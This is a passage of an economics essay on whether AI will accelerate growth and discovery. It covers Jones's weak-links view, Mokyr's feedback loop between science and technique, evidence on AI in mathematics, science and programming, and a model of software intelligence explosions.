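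Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some physical jobs for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. A Bayesian Investor post predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at any of these jobs that growth requires. It argues that robots' software can already learn roughly as well as people can, that the remaining problems are mostly ordinary engineering, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040. The post attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to when general-purpose robots will arrive. Once they arrive, energy and other physical limits would replace human labour as the weak links.

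Robots would matter more than the formula for infinite productivity suggests. With σ at 0.3, the formula implies that making all physical and cognitive labour free and unlimited would raise GDP by only 60 percent. But it assumes that the amount of work existing machines do stays fixed. Once robots can also build more machines without people, growth can explode.

The forecast for 2030 is hard to believe at the scale that growth would require. Rewiring one house in a demonstration would show that a robot can do the task, but companies would still have to build millions of robots, and owners would have to trust them in homes and hospitals. Jones notes that more than twenty years have passed since a self-driving car won the US defence department's desert race in 2005, and cars still have human drivers in most places. Software has improved much faster recently than it did then, so the next technology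 of this kind may take less than twenty years to spread. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because their model leaves out robots.

### What Jones concedes

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones takes the possibility of a break with the past more seriously than the slow simulation alone would suggest. He grants in the January abstract that "the case can certainly be made that this time is different", because automating intelligence may have broader effects than earlier technologies had. In an interview with Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), he said he goes back and forth, since automation is centuries old but this kind "feels a little different". He still maintains that machines must take over the vast majority of weak links before growth can accelerate much. Kling (2026), in *AI links, 8/21/2026*, describes the essay as a fairly standard economist's view.

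Jones thinks AI's effect will be large even if it comes slowly. In his May slides, he expects it to be much larger between 2015 and 2045 than the internet's was between 1990 and 2020. Some of the benefits may hardly appear in GDP. Conversable Economist highlights his point that faster medical research could give people now alive many more years of good health.

In mid-2026 Jones went on leave from Stanford to join the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm. *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, an announcement by Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), also reports that he co-leads a group advising the Federal Reserve on productivity and jobs. The January and March versions of his work with Tonetti came out before the move, and the Anthropic Institute published his paper with Korinek after it. Anthropic has an interest in how people see the economic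 effects of AI, though Jones's argument for a slow acceleration does little to promote its products.

Jones adds that weak links could delay the benefits of AI but not the harms. Growth speeds up only when machines have strengthened nearly every link, but an attacker has to break only one. Jones gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an attack could happen decades before machines can do tasks such as looking after a dementia patient at night.

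## What does Mokyr's account imply about AI?

In models of automated research, AI mainly adds research effort. Mokyr's account of useful knowledge suggests that AI could also change how easily one discovery leads to another. Mokyr himself presents AI as the latest in a long line of scientific instruments. The Nobel Prize committee wrote that AI could strengthen the feedback loop he describes, but neither he nor the committee has said by how much.

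### Taller ladders

In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) asked whether growth can last. He argued that growth from more capital, more trade and better institutions runs into diminishing returns, but he doubts that growth from technology does. Pessimists such as Gordon think that inventors have picked most of the low-hanging fruit. Mokyr answered that science provides "taller and taller ladders", that the best fruit may be near the top, and that the tree is still growing.

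The ladders in his examples are mostly instruments. One example is X-ray crystallography, which physicists developed in the 1910s. A crystal's regularly spaced atoms scatter X-rays into a pattern, from which scientists can work out how the atoms are arranged. Four decades later, Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images helped biologists discover the structure of DNA. Mokyr credits the technique with more than 20 Nobel prizes. Another example is Lister's microscope, which let doctors see bacteria clearly. In the published lecture, excerpted in Conversable Economist, he adds the laser, which physicists used to detect gravitational waves in 2015.

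AI is next on Mokyr's list. He called it "a fabulous RA", or research assistant, and showed a paragraph praising it as the best RA ever devised. He said ChatGPT had written the paragraph in less than 20 seconds. In an interview two days earlier, he compared AI to the telescope through which Galileo saw the moons of Jupiter (Nobel Prize, *Transcript from an interview with Joel Mokyr*, 2025).

But scientists already had many such ladders in the twentieth century. American research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, even as scientists acquired computers, lasers and much better microscopes. The measured decline already includes the help these instruments gave, so the ladder argument implies faster growth only if AI helps more than those instruments did. Mokyr said on Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't* in November 2026 that history offers no evidence that people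 will ever run out of ideas. He is probably right, but growth can still slow if each idea takes more effort to find.

Mokyr was also optimistic before today's AI. In *The past and the future of innovation* (2018), he concluded that there was no technological reason for growth in welfare to slow down.

### A convenient tool

The ChatGPT Is Eating the World blog post *Nobel Prize in Economics co-winner Joel Mokyr sees AI innovation as progress* quotes a milder comparison that Mokyr gave the Wall Street Journal. He expects AI to do for information what the computer did in the 1950s and 1960s and the personal computer did in the 1980s and 1990s. He expects it to be "a very convenient tool" that improves access to knowledge.

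This is a modest growth forecast. American TFP grew by only 0.8 percent a year between 1973 and 1990, when personal computers first reached offices. Steam was also slow to raise productivity. An IMF article (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that its effect became noticeable only after 1830, more than a century after Newcomen's engine. Mokyr also uses the computer to argue that early users underestimate a technology. He saw his first IBM PC as a handy word processor and never imagined watching films on it.

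In all these comparisons, a person uses the tool. Mokyr says in *The Optimistic Economist*, a university magazine profile (Kulke 2026), that "AI cannot replace human intelligence". The subtitle of *The Third Great Transition* (Galor 2026) refers instead to "autonomous AI-driven innovation". Mathematics has already moved in that direction. *The two spheres of knowledge production* (Pearce 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao describing machines that work through hundreds of problems at a time. That is more than a research assistant does, so Mokyr's comparison may understate what AI can add.

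### Three ways to strengthen the loop

The Nobel Prize committee says Mokyr's research implies that AI "could reinforce the feedback" between the two kinds of knowledge, so that useful knowledge grows faster. *Will AI drive the next wave of innovation—or stall it?*, a write-up by the business school CEIBS of a speech Mokyr gave in Shanghai in March 2026, says AI has already shown that it can do this. That wording is the school's, and its evidence is mainly that chatbots can digest large amounts of data quickly. Mokyr's theory suggests three ways AI could strengthen the feedback.

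AI could make existing knowledge easier to access. Mokyr said on the podcast that much innovation recombines existing ideas, which people can do only if they know what exists. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes these models as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated. A battery engineer can now ask a chatbot to explain chemistry papers that she would not have found or understood on her own. Checking the answer is harder, and Mokyr expects AI to make fact and fiction more difficult to tell apart. AI also can't pass on craft knowledge that nobody has recorded.

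Easier access to knowledge doesn't necessarily save time. In Conversable Economist (2022), an editor writes that he no longer spends half a day a week in the library, but guesses that he now spends more than the time saved on reading a wider range of articles. If so, easier access improves his work rather than increasing his output.

AI could also improve the instruments of science. Unlike a telescope, which collects new observations, AI mostly finds patterns in existing data. Mokyr's examples include GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that identified 2.2 million new crystal structures. Laboratories still have to make these materials and find uses for them.

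Finally, AI could turn science into working techniques faster. cpwalker's essay *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, which applies Mokyr's theory to AI, gives the example of Mitra Chem, a battery company. Its software has thermodynamics and electrochemistry built in, so a small team can use sciences that its members have not mastered. The company reports getting from the laboratory to production in 90 percent less time.

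Mokyr's history suggests that a shortage of skilled workers could limit the gain from faster design by AI. He said in Conversations with Tyler's *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (2026) that inventors do little good without people who can scale up, install and maintain their inventions. He also recalled that early railways had enough money but too few engineers, according to *Нобелевский лауреат Мокир* (2026) in the Russian government newspaper Российская газета.

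### A faster loop or a diverging one?

In the two-equation illustration of Mokyr's loop, b measures how much techniques help science, and c measures how much science helps techniques. If the other two exponents are 0.5, growth speeds up only if b · c is above 0.25.

AI could make the loop faster by multiplying the yearly flow of new knowledge without changing b or c. Or it could raise b and c, so that each further advance in one kind of knowledge does more for the other. If they rise enough, the loop diverges, meaning that growth keeps speeding up. The table compares the growth rate of knowledge in the two cases. Without AI, b = c = 0.4 and growth starts at 2 percent. In the faster loop, AI doubles both flows. In the diverging loop, AI raises b and c to 0.6 but leaves today's flows unchanged.

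| Year | Without AI | Faster loop | Diverging loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| 125 | 1.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 250 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 500 | 1.0% | 1.3% | infinite |

The faster loop has the higher growth rate for 125 years and the larger stock of knowledge for 250 years, even though its growth slows from the start. An early jump in discovery would therefore not show that the loop diverges.

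A single excellent AI system is most naturally modeled as a one-time increase in the flow of new science. To raise b, later improvements in technology would also have to help science more than past improvements did. Doubling the stock of techniques raises the flow of new science by 32 percent if b is 0.4 and by 52 percent if b is 0.6. Growth also depends on c. If better instruments raised b to 0.6 but c stayed at 0.4, b · c would be 0.24, and growth would still fade.

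Neither Mokyr nor the committee says which case they have in mind. In the lecture, Mokyr says the loop "possibly diverges", and in an interview with Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 49* (2025), he said that it may never settle down and may keep expanding forever. Knowledge also keeps expanding forever in the first column, though at an ever slower percentage rate, so his remarks fit either case. The committee's statement that AI could add useful knowledge more quickly also fits both.

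### Prediction without explanation

Suppose an AI system correctly predicts which of a million molecules will kill a dangerous bacterium, but nobody can explain why they work. Doctors get a new drug, but its epistemic base is as narrow as that of Appert's method for bottling food. Mokyr's theory implies that such techniques soon stop improving. He makes the same point in his published lecture, using fruit picking as a metaphor: without a better understanding of nature, "eventually the picking will become leaner and leaner."

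AI may also weaken the link from practice back to science. cpwalker argues that when Watt's engine lost steam, Watt knew it well enough to rule out a bad seal before he consulted a scientist. An engineer whose software wrongly predicts that a battery material will work will have more trouble finding the cause. It could be a gap in the theory, but it could also be an error in the model, a bad sample or a faulty sensor. She is less likely to recognize a gap in the theory if she knows little about the science built into the software.

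Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, raise the related concern that AI could discourage people from learning. A Chinese news summary, 潮新闻's *AI给人类世界带来了什么，听听诺奖得主怎么说* (2026), gives the example of doctors who rely on AI for diagnoses. Each patient gets an answer, but the doctors stop building up experience. If most professions do the same, general knowledge gradually disappears. In the paper's model, making AI more accurate beyond some point discourages so much learning that society ends up worse off.

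In the illustration, AI would then raise c while lowering b. If c rises from 0.4 to 0.6 but b falls from 0.4 to 0.25, b · c falls from 0.16 to 0.15. The loop would be slightly weaker, even though science would be easier to put to practical use.

One reply is that prediction already counts as knowledge in Mokyr's sense, because his propositional knowledge includes regularities that nobody can explain, such as those in Beighton's tables of cylinder sizes. Reliable predictions also reduce the trial and error needed. If a steelmaker has 15,625 recipes to choose from, an AI system that picks out the 25 most promising saves as much work as a theory that does so.

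But an explanation can also apply to things that nobody has tried. Pump-makers could predict the ten-metre limit of a suction pump, but it was Torricelli's explanation of it that eventually led to the steam engine. A better table of pump heights probably could not have done the same.

AI can also help find explanations. cpwalker cites Kosmos, an AI research system from October 2025 that linked heart scarring to a group of metabolic pathways, a connection that experts confirmed. Kosmos was right about 85 percent of the time when it analysed data, but only 58 percent when it interpreted the combined results. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the gap may well have narrowed.

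The link from practice to science also depends on how people organize their work. In 2020, Toyota engineers found that their solid-state batteries were failing because pores formed at an internal boundary and caused cracks, which no theory had predicted. Academic partners used the finding to revise the theory, which gave the engineers better design rules. cpwalker suggests collecting failed AI predictions from many companies, much as regulators collect reports of side effects from doctors, so that researchers can look for patterns. Companies have reasons to keep their failures secret, but they may be able to pool data without revealing it to one another, as ten drug companies did when they trained shared models on 2.6 billion confidential data points.

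The worry that AI predicts without explaining is therefore most serious where people use AI as a finished product and nobody records its mistakes, and much weaker where researchers use it to look for causes.

### When institutions fall behind

Mokyr is far less optimistic about institutions. "Count on the human race to mess things up", he said in Marketplace's *Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr on innovation, AI, and humans messing things up* (2025). His lecture names four conditions for creating new useful knowledge. Talented people need rewards, and protection when they challenge accepted views. Ideas must compete in an open market where nobody has too much power. Creative people must be free to move. The government should be neither too controlling nor too absent.

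Mokyr thinks the rewards are better than ever, but he sees threats to the other conditions. Populists teach voters to distrust scientists. Disinformation spreads on social media, and people who believe it dismiss evidence against it. Immigration restrictions keep foreign researchers out of American universities and companies. He also worries about tariffs and sanctions, and about rivalry between states, which encouraged research after Sputnik but led to war in 1914.

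Competition between countries offers some protection, as it did in early modern Europe. Mokyr told Aventine that cuts to American research funding would push innovation to China and Europe and slow the world's progress only a little. But researchers can escape a hostile government only if another country lets them in, so closing borders would do more damage if many countries did it at once.

AI could damage the open market for ideas. According to the Chinese summary, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* argues that AI systems amplify majority views and give whoever controls them power over what counts as knowledge. Researchers may also become less open. According to Tao, mathematicians used to publish lists of problems to inspire students, but are now "reluctant to share their favorite problems" because someone with an AI system may solve them first. Scholars in the Republic of Letters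 shared ideas to earn a reputation, and that reward shrinks if a machine finds the result first.

Mokyr's most general warning is that technology may change too quickly for institutions to adapt. Species can adapt to a slowly changing environment, he argues, but a sudden shock can cause mass extinction. In the past, institutions usually adapted, but slowly. If schools, courts and labour laws need 20 years to adjust to a major technology, they are up to date half of the time when one arrives every 40 years, but never catch up when one arrives every ten years.

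Mokyr's theory therefore includes a mechanism that can slow growth, which the growth models lack. If AI speeds up the loop, it also makes adaptation harder, and failing institutions could then slow the loop down. Mokyr does not say how fast is too fast. According to the podcast's summary, he thinks investment in AI looks like a bubble but still wants innovation to move faster, because climate change and ageing populations are urgent problems.

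### Conditions without a growth rate

Mokyr's account therefore implies that AI should add to useful knowledge if people can reach and test knowledge, skilled workers can put it to use, and institutions hold up. The account does not give an annual rate or imply that growth must keep speeding up.

Mokyr declines to put a number on AI's effect. He told Aventine that it would be "rash and irresponsible" to say how AI will change things, and compared the question to asking Newcomen what the steam engine would do. He doesn't expect AI to create abundance, and he would be "quite happy" if it kept society from deteriorating as the climate changes, debts grow and populations age. In that case, AI could be very valuable without raising growth above its past rate. The Russian article reports that he thinks treatments to slow ageing could matter more than AI if they extend human life by half.

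Even a large increase in useful knowledge might not raise measured economic growth. Mokyr argues that statisticians designed GDP for an economy that produced mostly wheat and steel, and that it misses much of what people gain from services such as GPS and WhatsApp.

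## Is AI already raising the rate of useful discovery?

By late 2026 AI systems had solved several famous open problems in mathematics, and most scientists used AI in some part of their work. Neither fact shows that useful discovery has sped up. In the growth models, new ideas matter because they raise output, and an idea that nobody can test or use doesn't raise output, however hard it was to find.

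### What a count of papers misses

The right measure of useful discovery would weight each new idea by its value. Suppose inventors produce 100 ideas in one year, 99 worth $1 million each and one worth $900 million. The next year they produce 200 ideas, each worth $1 million. The number of ideas has doubled, but their total value has fallen by 80 percent. Nobody can observe these values directly, so economists count papers, patents or lines of code instead.

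AI makes such counts less reliable because it makes papers and code easier to produce. A chemist who can draft a paper in two days instead of ten may split one finding into three papers. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before journals review them, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and limited each submitter to two papers a month. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose in October, to 42,152. If every paper contained an equally good idea, discovery in these fields would be growing by about 40 percent a year.

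Citations give more weight to papers that other researchers use, but they don't measure a paper's value to the economy. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*, found that scientists who used AI tools had more impact, while science as a whole concentrated on a narrower range of topics. The greater impact may simply reflect able scientists adopting AI first. But if AI draws researchers towards the same topics, more of their work will overlap, which lowers λ. Doubling research effort yields 1.41 times as many ideas a year when λ is 0.5, but only 1.23 times when λ is 0.3.

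Papers and patents also appear long after the work behind them. TFP reflects the value of ideas, but it reflects many other things too, and it is the last of these measures to respond. For now, the most informative evidence comes from following research from discovery to testing to use.

### Theorems and calculations

The clearest gains are in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI followed in November. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed on his blog. The proofs settle a 1970s question about which formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently. The next day, OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts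 calls the two big open problems in optimization.

Matrix multiplication shows how far a great discovery can be from any economic use. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows each takes about n³ steps by the usual method. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.81 in 1969, and others had lowered it to 2.376 by 1990. The next three decades of work lowered it by only about 0.005. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Research productivity on this problem had been falling for decades, and AI reversed the decline within weeks. If the proof is correct, the exponent can't be lowered any further, so more research on lowering it would have no value.

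With 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is only a billion, but Maier points out that the result won't change practical computing. The exponent describes how the number of steps grows for very large tables, and it ignores any constant multiplier. If the new method took a million times n^2.25 steps, for example, it would beat the usual one only for tables with more than 100 million rows. In Mokyr's terms, the discovery has added to propositional knowledge but has not yet produced a better technique.

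Many mathematicians object to treating such results as the goal. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on September 11, 2026. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem has no practical use, but its proof connected two distant areas of mathematics and gave researchers new methods. A proof that nobody learned from would add one fact to the stock of ideas but do little to help researchers discover more.

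The objection is strongest when nobody studies the machine's proof, but people did study the one for matrix multiplication. Maier reports that Rafael Pass found an independent proof of the faster method, and that three other mathematicians showed that methods of this type can't achieve an exponent below 9/4. Shpilka (2026) explained the result to other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. That work took human effort, which may become the scarce input if machines produce proofs faster than people can understand them.

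AI has benefited physics by making some calculations cheaper. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right. The graders had marked several of its answers wrong until they found that the experts had made the mistakes. The model's work cost $116 in total. If an expert's day costs $500, having experts do the same work would have cost about $25,000.

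But AI agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which physicists use known techniques to extend a known result. Before anyone can do such a calculation, somebody has to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into something they can calculate. In the team's experience, agents tend to propose uninteresting questions, and they seldom switch to an easier problem when the first one proves too hard.

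GPT-6 Astra did much worse on *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a set of 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics. Four AI models judged the answers without reference solutions and put its success rate at 14 percent. If they were right, it still solved about eleven problems that nobody had solved before.

### Hours saved and projects started

AI helps most scientists mainly by saving them time. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 British and American scientists for Google and MIT. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they spent on more research. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as running experiments or collecting data.

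If AI speeds up only the early stages of research, we would expect a growing backlog. A laboratory that can test 20 hypotheses a month gains from having 40 to choose from only if it can tell which 20 are better.

The seven hours may also be too high. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Of the scientists who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output.

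Usage records suggest that AI helps least with some of the work scientists consider most important. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI model. Data analysis made up about a third of sessions in the chat product and nearly half in Claude Code, its programming tool. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that scientists rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) examined ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of their use.

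Usage records can't show what the same scientists would have achieved without AI. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial, Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). In March 2026 the company gave two months of free access to Claude Code to 400 social scientists who did not yet use such tools regularly, and compared them with a control group. After six months, the group with free access had started 14 percent more projects involving data than the control group. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (2026), they had submitted or posted only 3.5 percent more papers, a difference that could be due to chance. An AI grader rated the two groups' papers as equally good.

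This result does not rule out an increase in papers. The plausible range for the effect runs from a 6.4 percent fall to a 14.5 percent rise, so all of the extra projects could still be turning into papers. Six months is also too short for many projects to finish. In the control group, 35 percent of members used AI for analysis, compared with 42 percent of those with free access. The trial therefore measured the effect of somewhat more AI use, and the effect of having AI at all could be larger.

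The trial does show why simple comparisons of users and non-users mislead. Faisal reports that 248 researchers who had adopted coding agents before the trial posted 27 percent more papers than those who had not. Much of that gap probably comes from differences between early adopters and other researchers, since the randomly assigned group showed no such increase.

### From code to software that people use

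Programming is the best field for seeing gains shrink from one stage to the next, because developers leave a public record of almost every step. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compares those who adopted AI tools with similar developers one year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from automatic code completion to agents that work on their own.

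| Stage | Output after adopting AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Judged by lines of code, AI would seem to have made programmers 17 times as productive, but the increase is 30 percent when judged by releases. Before a release, people have to decide what to build, review the changes and make sure the parts work together.

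Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between what AI produces and the human work that follows is 0.25, lower even than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. At that value, making half of the work free and unlimited would raise output by only 26 percent, close to the increase in releases. But the estimate comes from a period when people still reviewed most code, and σ would matter less if AI also did the reviewing.

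A new release is useful only if somebody wants it. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps has risen in most of the four large app marketplaces they examined. But use of new apps in their first three months did not increase, and a larger share of apps had hardly any users. The same may be true of books. They cite research showing that new book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell.

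These figures leave out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the economic value may be. A bank that automates its loan checks, for example, doesn't need anyone to download an app. Customers will also need time to find the good apps among so many new ones.

Better evidence from experiments is getting harder to collect. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, ran a trial in early 2025 in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by about 20 percent. It began another in August 2025 with newer tools. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that the new results were unreliable, partly because many programmers now refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would understate AI's benefits.

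### Waiting for the laboratory

Hall reports that AI has not sped up drug discovery or experimental biology nearly as much as it has mathematics. A computer can check a proof, but testing whether a molecule cures a disease requires an experiment. Robots can run some chemistry experiments, but animal experiments are much harder to automate, and automated laboratories are expensive.

Some drugs designed with AI have been tested in patients. In 2025, researchers at Insilico Medicine and elsewhere published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. They had used AI to help choose both the protein the drug targets and the molecule itself. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients and mainly tested safety, so it can't show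 that AI-designed drugs succeed more often than others.

Faster design alone has limited value in drug development. Suppose it takes four years to find a promising molecule and eight years to test it. If AI cuts the first stage to one year, the total falls only from twelve years to nine. Better predictions of which molecules will work could matter more. If one drug in ten passes its trials today and AI raises that to two in ten, the same number of trials will yield twice as many drugs. Nobody will know for years whether AI is raising the success rate, because drugs designed with today's AI have yet to go through those trials.

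New materials, such as the crystals that GNoME identified, face a similar delay, and someone also has to find a way to manufacture the useful ones cheaply. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44 percent more materials with AI and turned them into more patents and products. But in May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). His study had been the most direct evidence that AI raises useful discovery in industry, and no comparably detailed study has replaced it.

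### More effort or better research?

In the idea production function, AI could raise research effort, R, or the number of ideas that a given effort produces, δ. It could also leave the supply of useful ideas unchanged.

The hours that scientists save are most naturally treated as a rise in R. Suppose a scientist works 45 hours a week and puts all seven saved hours back into research. She now does what used to take 52 hours. If every researcher did the same, R would rise by about 16 percent. With λ/(1 − φ) between 0.29 and 0.4, the stock of ideas would eventually be 4 to 6 percent larger than otherwise, which equals two or three years of growth at 2 percent. This is probably an upper limit for savings of this size, because bottlenecks in testing will limit some of the extra effort.

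Low-cost physics calculations also raise R, but only for one task among many. Their effect depends on whether physicists can find enough good questions for the machines to work on.

AI raises δ only if it improves the choice of what to try. An AI system that doubled the share of drugs passing their trials would double δ for drug research. Doubling δ can increase the stock of ideas much more than doubling R, because it adds discoveries without adding duplicated work. With λ = 0.5 and φ = −0.3, doubling R eventually makes the stock of ideas 1.3 times as large, while doubling δ makes it 1.7 times as large. The mathematical proofs could reflect a higher δ, if AI finds approaches that people would have missed. But they could equally come from a huge amount of machine effort, which would count as R.

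| Result | Most likely effect |
|---|---|
| Scientists save seven hours a week | Higher R, until testing becomes the limit |
| AI does expert calculations for a few dollars | Higher R in one task |
| AI proves famous theorems | Higher R or δ in mathematics, with no effect on output yet |
| Programmers release 30 percent more software | Higher R if the software is useful |
| More new apps, but no more use of them | No change in useful ideas |
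| More hypotheses than laboratories can test | No change until someone tests them |
| A higher share of drugs pass their trials | Higher δ, not yet observed |

Much larger effects on R are possible. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report on scientists, the report's economic model implies that AI's current abilities could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. Output in those fields could rise 15- or 16-fold if AI did every step that involves no physical work. Benjamin Jones, who proposed the burden of knowledge, is one of the report's main authors. The report presents these figures as scenarios based on its assumptions, not as forecasts.

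### How soon would productivity show it?

TFP shows no clear sign of faster discovery so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Such gains would mostly reflect people using AI in ordinary work, so they would be little evidence of new ideas.

But an effect of the size that scientists report would be too small to detect in these statistics. If TFP grows by 1.2 percent a year, raising research effort by 16 percent would increase TFP growth to about 1.4 percent at first. Suppose TFP growth typically varies by 1.5 percentage points from one year to the next for other reasons. A statistician would need more than 200 years of data to be confident that the 0.2-point increase was not due to chance, and the increase would have faded long before then.

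Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, could fall at first. They measure research effort by spending, so if companies raise their research budgets by 10 percent to pay for AI while TFP growth stays the same, measured research productivity drops by about 9 percent. It would recover only when the new ideas reached production.

Earlier technologies such as electricity and computers took decades to affect productivity. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but as the economic historian Paul David pointed out, American manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Factory owners had at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the whole factory. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age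 was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor.

AI is spreading faster than either of those did. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a survey in which 58 percent of researchers worldwide used AI tools in 2025, up from 37 percent a year earlier. In Anthropic's trial report, regular use of coding agents among quantitative social scientists rose from 20 to 40 percent between March and October 2026. But fast adoption removes only part of the delay, because building laboratories, running trials and reorganizing how scientists check one another's work take years.

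The lack of an effect on TFP four years after ChatGPT's release is weak evidence that AI will never have one. The history of electricity is equally weak evidence that it will, because it leaves out the technologies that were expected to raise productivity and never did. If AI is raising the rate of useful discovery, other signs should appear well before TFP rises. Backlogs of untested hypotheses should start to shrink, more drugs should pass their trials, and people should start using the extra software that AI helps write.

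## Could AI that improves AI start a growth explosion?

AI may speed up AI research long before it speeds up drug trials, and the better AI that results could speed up AI research further. If this feedback loop is strong enough, AI could improve faster and faster on the same computer chips, an outcome known as a *software intelligence explosion*. This could happen without an explosion in economic growth.

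### When the loop speeds up

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work AI does on a given number of chips. It rises when researchers find better algorithms or training methods. The idea production function then becomes

new efficiency per year = δ · R^λ · A^φ.

Suppose that AI does all of this research on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. In the general models of automated research, new ideas first had to raise income, which then paid for more machines. Here they add researchers directly. Replacing R with A and dividing both sides by A gives

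growth rate of efficiency = δ · A^λ / A^(1−φ).

Progress speeds up if λ is above 1 − φ and slows down if it is below. The AI literature usually writes the condition for an explosion as r > 1, where

r = λ / (1 − φ).

This ratio is between 0.29 and 0.4 for the whole economy. It measures how many times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example on each side of the threshold. In both, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency. Each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one example and 1.5 times as many in the other.

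| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (r = 0.63) | Months | Papers needed (r = 1.71) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Discovery gets harder in both cases. With r = 0.63, the difficulty grows faster than the number of researchers, so progress slows down. With r = 1.71, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. Efficiency would become infinite after eight months, but the physical limits of the chips would stop its growth first.

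Progress could be very fast even with r below 1. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a month and r is 0.7, it rises about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought compares that to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems today from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

### Estimates of r

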